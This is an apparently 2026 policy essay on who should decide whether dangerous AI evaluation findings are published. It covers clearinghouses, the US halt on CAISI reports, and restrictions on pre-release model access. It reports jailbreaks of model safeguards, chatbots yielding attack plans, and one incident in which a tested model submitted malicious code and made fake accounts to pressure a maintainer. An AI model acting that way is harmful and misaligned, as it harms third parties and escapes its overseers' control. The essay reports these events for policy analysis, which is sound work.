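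Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and AI company staff with security clearances would share secret information with each other. Companies would report capability findings, dangerous prompts and outputs, and signs of misuse. Intelligence agencies would tell companies what hostile groups were trying to do, so that companies could design better tests and safeguards. The center would also run classified evaluations and assess the hazards of releasing sensitive data.

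To persuade companies to take part, Hersman wants firewalls that stop regulators and police from using what companies share to punish them, and legal protection for those acting in good faith. Companies would help govern the center. She would start with biological risks, because cybersecurity already has better channels.

Hersman cites related proposals from other groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a single federal point for information on AI risk, and two Washington think tanks proposed more sharing between government and companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, but Hersman thought it focused too much on cyber threats and left the partnerships ad hoc.

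The fusion center would operate under more secrecy than the 2024 clearinghouse. Only US citizens could get clearance, and the process would take time, so Hersman expects a small core of cleared experts, with one-off briefings for others and less classified versions of some reports. Export law is also an obstacle, as it was for the H5N1 papers. A laboratory that passes on a controlled finding can face civil or criminal penalties, so saying nothing is safer. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the rules. Sharing findings with other countries that need them raises further problems, and O'Brien and colleagues left systems outside the United States to later research.

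### How a custodian changes the curse

If all evaluators report to the same custodian, none of them has to ask the others whether they have a finding too. The custodian can count how many evaluators have made the same discovery and see whether they agree about its dangers. The evaluators can also decide whom to trust before any of them has a sensitive finding to report.

A custodian that ignores the evaluators' opinions errs as often as any other single decider, 15.9% of the time for findings of V* = −1 or +1. Averaging five evaluators' estimates would cut that to 1.3% if their errors are independent, but only to about 10% if half the variance in those errors is shared.

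Neither design includes this step. Under O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, reporters would submit evidence about the model but not their view on whether to publish, and nobody would tell them how many others had found the same thing. Adding a question about publication to the form would take almost no effort. The IBBIS committee brings several experts together, but it decides who may see the data after the researchers have decided to restrict it.

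A custodian also cannot stop evaluators who never use it from publishing. Suppose twenty independent evaluators have a finding with V* = −1, and fifteen of them give it to a custodian that never releases it. The other five still decide for themselves, and the chance that at least one of them publishes is 57.8%. Nineteen of the twenty would have to use the custodian to reduce that chance to 15.9%.

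The IBBIS scheme had no power over anyone else who discovered the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left other channels open, describing their system as a minimum for sharing information. They noted that giving more outside researchers access to models makes it more likely that somebody will find a problem, but also increases the number of people who could make it public. They suggested rewarding people who report privately.

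The fusion center would help less with this problem, because Hersman designed it for government and the leading companies. Those companies already have commercial reasons to keep dangerous details private. The evaluators most able to publish alone, such as a university group testing an open-weight model, would have no obvious place in it.

Sharing a finding with a custodian also increases the number of people who could leak it. The proposed working group on biological weapons would have twelve government bodies, including the board that voted on the H5N1 papers, and a few more agencies would join every group. If three people at each of the twelve saw a report, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 30%. The unilateralist's curse would then apply within the custodian, since the official most eager to warn the public could do so alone. O'Brien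 and colleagues would limit reports to what the clearinghouse needs for triage, which reduces the harm from a leak but not its likelihood. Classification would deter leaks more strongly because leakers would risk prison.

Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that anyone leaked the DNA screening weakness, although people at several companies and agencies knew about it. This is encouraging, but most of them had good reason to stay quiet until the patches were ready. Officials who thought their superiors were ignoring a danger would feel much more pressure to talk.

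A custodian can ignore a danger by mistake. In the clearinghouse, staff would triage a warning, a working group would verify it, and senior officials would decide whether to act. If each stage independently stopped a useful warning (V* = +1) 15.9% of the time, about 40% of useful warnings would be stopped. The figure would probably be lower because the stages would share evidence, but this is still a spoiler case, since any one stage could block a warning.

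A government can also ignore a finding on purpose. US agencies already have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own spying, and Kraprayoon and colleagues list it among the building blocks for their system. An agency that learned of a model's unusual skill at cyberattacks might prefer to use it quietly. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the clearinghouse to be impartial, with funding and staffing that protected its independence, but a clearinghouse inside government would struggle to stay impartial when another part of government wanted to use the capability. They also considered a clearinghouse outside government, which could hire more easily and might not need new legislation.

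Leaving other channels open gives evaluators some protection, since they can still publish a warning if no one acts on it. But then the least patient evaluator decides when the warning becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues call for deadlines for reporting a capability, but set none for telling the public. An agreed publication date would help. The custodian could withhold the method for as long as necessary, while the warning alone would be published after, say, six months, unless the custodian gave the evaluators a good reason to wait longer.

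Microsoft's team did something similar when it published the warning after thirteen months and left the data with IBBIS, but the team itself decided when to publish.

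## The US order to stop publishing evaluations in 2026

In June 2026 the White House reportedly ordered CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluator, to stop publishing evaluations, two months after a new model had shown an unusual ability to break into computer networks. A government can order the evaluators it employs not to publish, whereas a custodian can hold back findings only for evaluators who choose to use it.

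### What the British evaluator published

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It held back a general release and gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used the model to look for security flaws. UK AISI also tested the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so UK AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos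 Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

UK AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By then UK AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the first version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

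The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Ten attempts is also a small sample. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement between the two versions could be partly luck.

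UK AISI therefore published its conclusion, its scores, a general description of the tests and advice on basic security. Neither post contains instructions for an attack.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government computers, but one section sets up a way for the government to assess new models before their release:

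- Within 60 days, agencies had to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials.
- Developers can volunteer to have their models assessed. They would give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners.

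This section of the order also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a draft from May that had allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

BGR noted that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. But Commerce only advises, while the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI had become the government's main tester of AI models.

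The order also does not forbid anyone to publish. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it is not entirely clear who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took it to include the decision about sharing.

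The order also created a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a different body, one for findings about AI models.

### How far the halt reached

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would probably keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did.

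CAISI's later publications give some idea of how far the instruction reached. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows.

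The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That is too broad, because work on methods and at least one assessment of a Chinese model still came out. The center seems to have stopped publishing only its own assessments of American models. The pause also seems to have outlasted its stated reason, since the White House said it had finished the new testing framework by the start of August.

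The halt did not cover the whole federal government either. In November the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, published its own findings on chatbots. Its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce detailed plans for attacks despite the models' safeguards, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

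### What the silence withheld

By June the most important fact about Mythos Preview, its cyber capability, was already public, so the US order to stop publishing evaluations could not hide it from anyone who read the news. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic had called the model dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI based the article on public evidence. It noted that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and its launch had caused no catastrophe.

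The public lost a second opinion on Mythos Preview at a time when people disagreed about how much the first one, from UK AISI, meant. If CAISI had run ten more attempts at the same simulation and the model had again succeeded in three, the confidence interval for its success rate would have narrowed modestly, from 7–65% to about 12–54%. A different test would have helped more, because repeating UK AISI's test would miss whatever that test missed. The obvious choice was a network with active defenders, which UK AISI had not yet tried. CAISI kept testing and may have such results, but it could not tell the public.

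CAISI is also small. AP put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The British institute would therefore probably have supplied most of the public evidence anyway, at least on hacking.

The loss was larger where nobody else did the same work. CAISI used to report on how much Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers, but it reportedly left this out of its latest evaluations.

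### The case for stopping the reports

The White House has given few public reasons for the halt, but there is a serious argument for it. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager*, warns that advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them, and carry out complex operations with little human help. The *Journal* reported that officials were also worried about biological weapons. Publishing an official assessment would show attackers which model is worth stealing or whose safeguards are worth trying to bypass.

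Publishing evaluations might also help rival governments. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts expected other companies, including some in China, to match Mythos soon. It quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who thought China might be closer to a model like Mythos than many US policymakers hoped. A detailed American report would give Chinese developers a target and a way to measure their progress.

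CAISI can measure what an AI model does in a test, but the NSA is more likely to know what foreign hackers are trying to do and which American systems they could reach. A score that looks harmless to CAISI might give an enemy information it lacks, and the NSA might be unable to explain this without revealing a secret. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, this means the NSA's estimate of V*, the value of disclosure, has a smaller error than CAISI's. CAISI should then defer to the NSA even when the NSA gives no reasons.

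A pause can also be reversed, which publication can't. A blanket pause, unlike a selective one, avoids giving the kind of clue that Georgy Flerov found in the missing physics papers. The July assessment weakened this advantage only slightly, because readers still can't tell which American models worry CAISI.

These arguments support delaying some reports more than they support stopping all of them indefinitely. In July, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. If that holds, secrecy about what one American model can do loses much of its value within a year. The delay could still help if defenders use it to fix their systems, but they also need to know what the models can do. Once AISI had published its scores, similar scores from CAISI would have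 added little to what an attacker knew.

### Two letters from Congress

Budd wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's role, and asked only that the administration let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers build better tests. CAISI had also used them to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, which is compatible with some secrecy but not with a general halt to publication.

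Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August to ask why CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments and why it kept losing its leaders (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Collin Burns had lasted four days as director in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

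Khanna also asked about the missing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The administration had told CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan to do this research and publish it "as appropriate". This is the strongest point in either letter, because the security case for withholding results hardly applies to these. A finding that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points doesn't help anyone attack a power station, and people choosing a chatbot would benefit from knowing it. If the White House was trying to contain dangerous information, it should have decided which findings to withhold based on their content.

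### Secret rules for testing

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary testing framework was complete. The official would not describe it, and said it was unclassified but the administration was not "going to broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington the next day to review it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had not been briefed would have trouble deciding whether to take part.

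The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted, and the criteria for deciding who gets access to models. It does not ask for the classified tests or the threshold.

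The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

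Keeping the threshold secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The danger in revealing who takes part and on what terms is less clear. Protect Democracy is arguing its side in court, but one of its points is relevant to the unilateralist's curse. It says independent evaluators can't tell whether the government already tests for the problems they are studying, or whether their work duplicates or conflicts with the government's requirements.

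The lack of public rules also makes it harder for evaluators to follow a deference norm. A university group might be willing to ask the government before publishing a dangerous result, but it can't look up who decides or which findings the arrangement covers.

### A new name and a new reporting line

In September, Trump ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. By late October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

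Who oversees the center could matter more than its name. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. The center still had no permanent director, so the head of NIST, its parent institute, was filling in. Critics feared the White House would politicise the center's work, or the center would soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

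AP's account rests on two anonymous sources and describes an informal arrangement, so it doesn't show that anybody changed a finding. But independence matters more when one office decides for everyone. Suppose the decider dislikes bad news and publishes only if its estimate of V* is above one, rather than above zero. The chance of releasing a harmful finding (V* = −1) falls from 15.9% to 2.3%, but so does the chance of releasing a useful one (V* = +1), from 84.1% to 50%. In practice, the lost findings would probably include a disproportionate number that embarrassed the government or a company it favoured.

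### Deference inside one country

The NSA or the White House could be the designated decider under a deference norm. Both already exist and have authority over CAISI, and the NSA probably knows more about the threats than any evaluator does. But other evaluators don't have to follow the decider's decisions. The table shows what happens to a harmful finding (V* = −1) when one of several independent evaluators stops publishing and the rest continue.

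| Evaluators able to publish | Chance of publication before | Chance after one goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 49.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 96.2% |

The order to stop publishing evaluations is most useful when only one or two evaluators can test a model. It does almost nothing for an open-weight model that twenty groups have downloaded, so a government that wants to prevent disclosure also has a reason to limit access to models.

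The halt creates a spoiler case for useful findings, in which any one office can block publication. Before June, CAISI could presumably publish a model assessment once its own department agreed. Afterwards it also needed consent from White House officials and perhaps the NSA. Three offices deciding independently would wrongly block about 40% of useful findings, as would the three stages of the proposed clearinghouse, while a complete halt blocks all of them.

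A complete halt isn't really deference, because nobody weighs the individual findings. If every finding has a V* of either −1 or +1, a single neutral official who reviews each one and makes the usual mistakes does more good than harm unless over 84% of the findings are harmful. Only then is it better to publish nothing. Working attack methods might be harmful that often, but the conclusions and scores in CAISI's reports are very unlikely to be.

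Case-by-case review would have been slower and needed people with both technical skill and security clearance. The White House could still have set up a simple version in June, in which CAISI sent each report to the NSA, the NSA had perhaps 30 days to remove dangerous details, and CAISI published the rest. This would have protected the secrets in the security case and given Budd most of what he asked for.

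It would have applied only to CAISI, though. UK AISI answers to a different government and kept publishing throughout. On 28 September, in the fourth month of the American halt, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

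## Limiting who can test a model before release

The White House could not stop UK AISI from publishing, but it could influence the American companies that give UK AISI early access to their models. An evaluator that has never tested a model has no finding to disclose, so denying evaluators access lowers N, the number who could publish.

Limiting who can test a model before release works best for a closed model, which runs only on servers its developer controls. Until release, the developer decides who can test it. So a government that persuades a few developers doesn't have to persuade any evaluators, much as Gregory Breit needed to persuade only a few journal editors in 1940. The US government limited access to new models in this way three times in 2026.

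### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

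Two days after the launch, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The technique got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear whether Amazon acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

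Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 pm the company received a Commerce Department letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the letter.

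The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known.

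On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more requests that were harmless. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

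### Telling one government

Amazon reported its finding privately, as people who worry about information hazards usually recommend. Within about a day, Anthropic withdrew a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Publishing the finding would probably have had a smaller immediate effect, because ordinary readers can't order a company to do anything. The value of a disclosure, V*, therefore depends on both what the finding reveals and what the recipient can do.

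On the available evidence, the finding looks minor. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could produce the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic showed the report to. Officials may also have had information they did not share. Semafor reported that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish why.

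It is harder to say whether Amazon was a lone outlier, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Six companies called officials, which looks more like agreement. If each had judged independently, with a 15.9% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of all six doing so would be about 1 in 60,000. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the other five may have been reacting to Amazon's finding rather than their own. Nobody has said how many other companies tested Fable 5 and saw no reason to call.

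Amazon's motives are unclear too. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose, and it may have expected officials to ask quietly for a fix. An evaluator in its position has to predict how the recipient will react, which is hard when the recipient is a government with no settled procedure. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted before the testing process in the 2 June executive order could have begun. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the suspension could make AI companies less open with the government in future.

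One large advantage of a private report over publication is that the recipient can change its mind, as the government did when it reversed its decision in 18 days. But because of the suspension, anyone who had read the news by that Friday night knew that somebody had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 goes to approved customers

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

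OpenAI agreed to limit the release, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, beginning with GPT-6 Astra in early September.

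The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI received it less than two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The press article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that, according to OpenAI executives, the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not exist yet. In July, CNBC's sources said the White House would now approve the lists of partners who get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies took part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

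The list of approved users affects the unilateralist's curse more than the delay does. A government that chooses a model's first users also chooses most of the people who could discover something alarming about it. It can favour organisations that keep secrets well, but it can also exclude those most likely to criticise.

### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only. UK AISI had not tested it, the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), so the restriction did not yet cover every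 American developer.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the responses. A senior US official said the companies were American and this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment, but Anthropic appeared to have complied. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

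In June, the US and British governments both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim about every new model. The US may have gone first then too, but it evidently left time for the British tests.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it. President Trump's representatives did not immediately comment.

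### The security case

According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the official reason for the September request was that the White House wanted time to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. This is a good reason when a model can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Defenders who get the model first can use it to look for flaws in their own systems, and even a few weeks' head start could help.

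Each extra tester also adds risks besides disclosure. In July, models that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people. AISI (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, but the next accident could be worse. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so excluding one careful foreign institute removes only part of the danger, whereas better containment would reduce it wherever models are tested.

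Theft is another concern. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, said that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. That is a stronger reason to tighten security at the companies than to exclude testers, who can often work without a copy of the model.

Officials also had to decide quickly in June. If they thought Amazon's technique might be the first sign of a much broader weakness, it was reasonable to suspend access for a few days while CAISI checked. Shutting out every foreign national for 18 days is harder to defend, especially since Anthropic says it was already blocking access from hostile countries.

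### Fewer leaks, fewer discoveries

The earlier calculations assumed that every evaluator already had the finding, but someone has to discover it first, which requires access to the model. Suppose a model has a dangerous weakness, and each evaluator with access independently has a 30% chance of finding it. Publishing the method would be harmful (V* = −1), but telling the developer privately would lead to a fix. Each evaluator that finds the weakness has the usual 15.9% chance of wrongly publishing it.

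| Evaluators with access | At least one finds the weakness | At least one publishes the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 51% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 62% |

Cutting the number of evaluators from twenty to five looks worthwhile, because the chance of a harmful publication falls by about 40 percentage points and someone will probably still find the weakness. Cutting it from five to two is much worse, because the chance of publication falls by only about 12 points while the chance of discovery falls by 32. The 30% figure is only an illustration, and evaluators who use the same tests would together find fewer weaknesses than the table shows. This is a reason to keep a foreign institute that has its own methods.

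Britain's exclusion in September was a greater loss than the exclusion of one evaluator usually is. CAISI had apparently stopped publishing its assessments of American models in June, so UK AISI was the only one of the two institutes that could still tell the public what it found. For the affected models, excluding UK AISI eliminated the chance that either institute would publish something harmful, but also the 84.1% chance that UK AISI would publish a useful finding (V* = +1).

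A fixed order of access would avoid most of this loss. US agencies could test a model for two weeks, then UK AISI for another two, and the developer would release it only after both had finished. The September request already put the US agencies first, but the reported terms didn't require developers to wait for the British tests before launching, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without them.

Unlike the order to CAISI, limiting access worked across a border, but it depended on the United States having the leading developers. It also gave other countries a reason to rely less on American AI. After the June suspension, politicians in France and Britain called for more control over the AI their countries use. If those countries develop strong models of their own, the United States will have less influence over who tests future models.

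### After release and outside the framework

Once a developer releases a closed model to the public, anyone with an account can test it, so the number of independent evaluators rises again. Restricting early access therefore only delays this increase, which helps little unless the developer uses the time to fix the model or defenders use it to prepare. With the June suspension, the government tried to restore the limit after release, which it could do only because Anthropic still controlled the servers.

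Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model. The US testing framework, which the White House completed in August but did not publish, excludes such models. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports this exclusion, citing people familiar with a private meeting between officials and AI companies. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests the aim was to help the United States compete with China. It quotes Martijn Rasser of the think tank SCSP, who objected that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

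The exclusion makes some sense for Chinese developers, because US officials have little power over what they release. It makes less sense for Meta and Nvidia, which also develop open models and attended the August meeting. Their models are as easy to restrict before release as anyone else's, and reviewing an open-weight model before release matters more because the developer can't withdraw it afterward.

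The exclusion also weakens the case for restricting closed models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-model developer Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. In July Moonshot launched its successor, Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the June suspension, then warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it restricted itself with rules that other countries ignored.

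## A joint UK-US publication: the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published an assessment of how well Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could hack. The two governments' evaluators agreed on a single text, which none of the earlier remedies had achieved. But neither government controlled the model, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it.

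Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its app and API on 16 July and promised to release the full weights by 27 July (Moonshot AI, 2026, *Kimi K3*). Until then, outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves (Axios, 2026, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*). The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights four days later, on schedule, as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

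### What the institutes found

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) ran two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each flaw, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network that UK AISI had used on Mythos Preview in April.

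The table compares Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The exact ExploitBench scores come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
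| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. As in April, the simulated network was an easier target than many real ones.

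One success in ten attempts is too little data to establish reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The failure on ExploitBench is firmer evidence. If the 41 tasks are a fair sample of similar flaws, a model that never achieves code execution on them probably has a true success rate below about 9%.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The scores therefore exaggerate how far Kimi K3 trails the US models as a tool for criminals. A hacker without special access might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

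### What they published and what they left out

The institutes published their conclusions, the scores, descriptions of both tests and the main limits of the evidence. They also gave the number of ExploitBench tasks on which each model reached each milestone. They did not publish transcripts, their prompts or the exploits the models wrote. This is close to what the Canadian guidance recommends. ExploitBench is public, so other evaluators could check that part of the work.

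A less obvious omission is the names of the leading US models that the assessment compared with Kimi K3. These were the newest American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published six days earlier, had named the US models it used for comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both several months old by then. The institutes gave no reason for the omission, though it would fit the halt on CAISI's assessments of American models. Leaving out the names made the comparison harder to check and protected very little, since UK AISI had already published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name.

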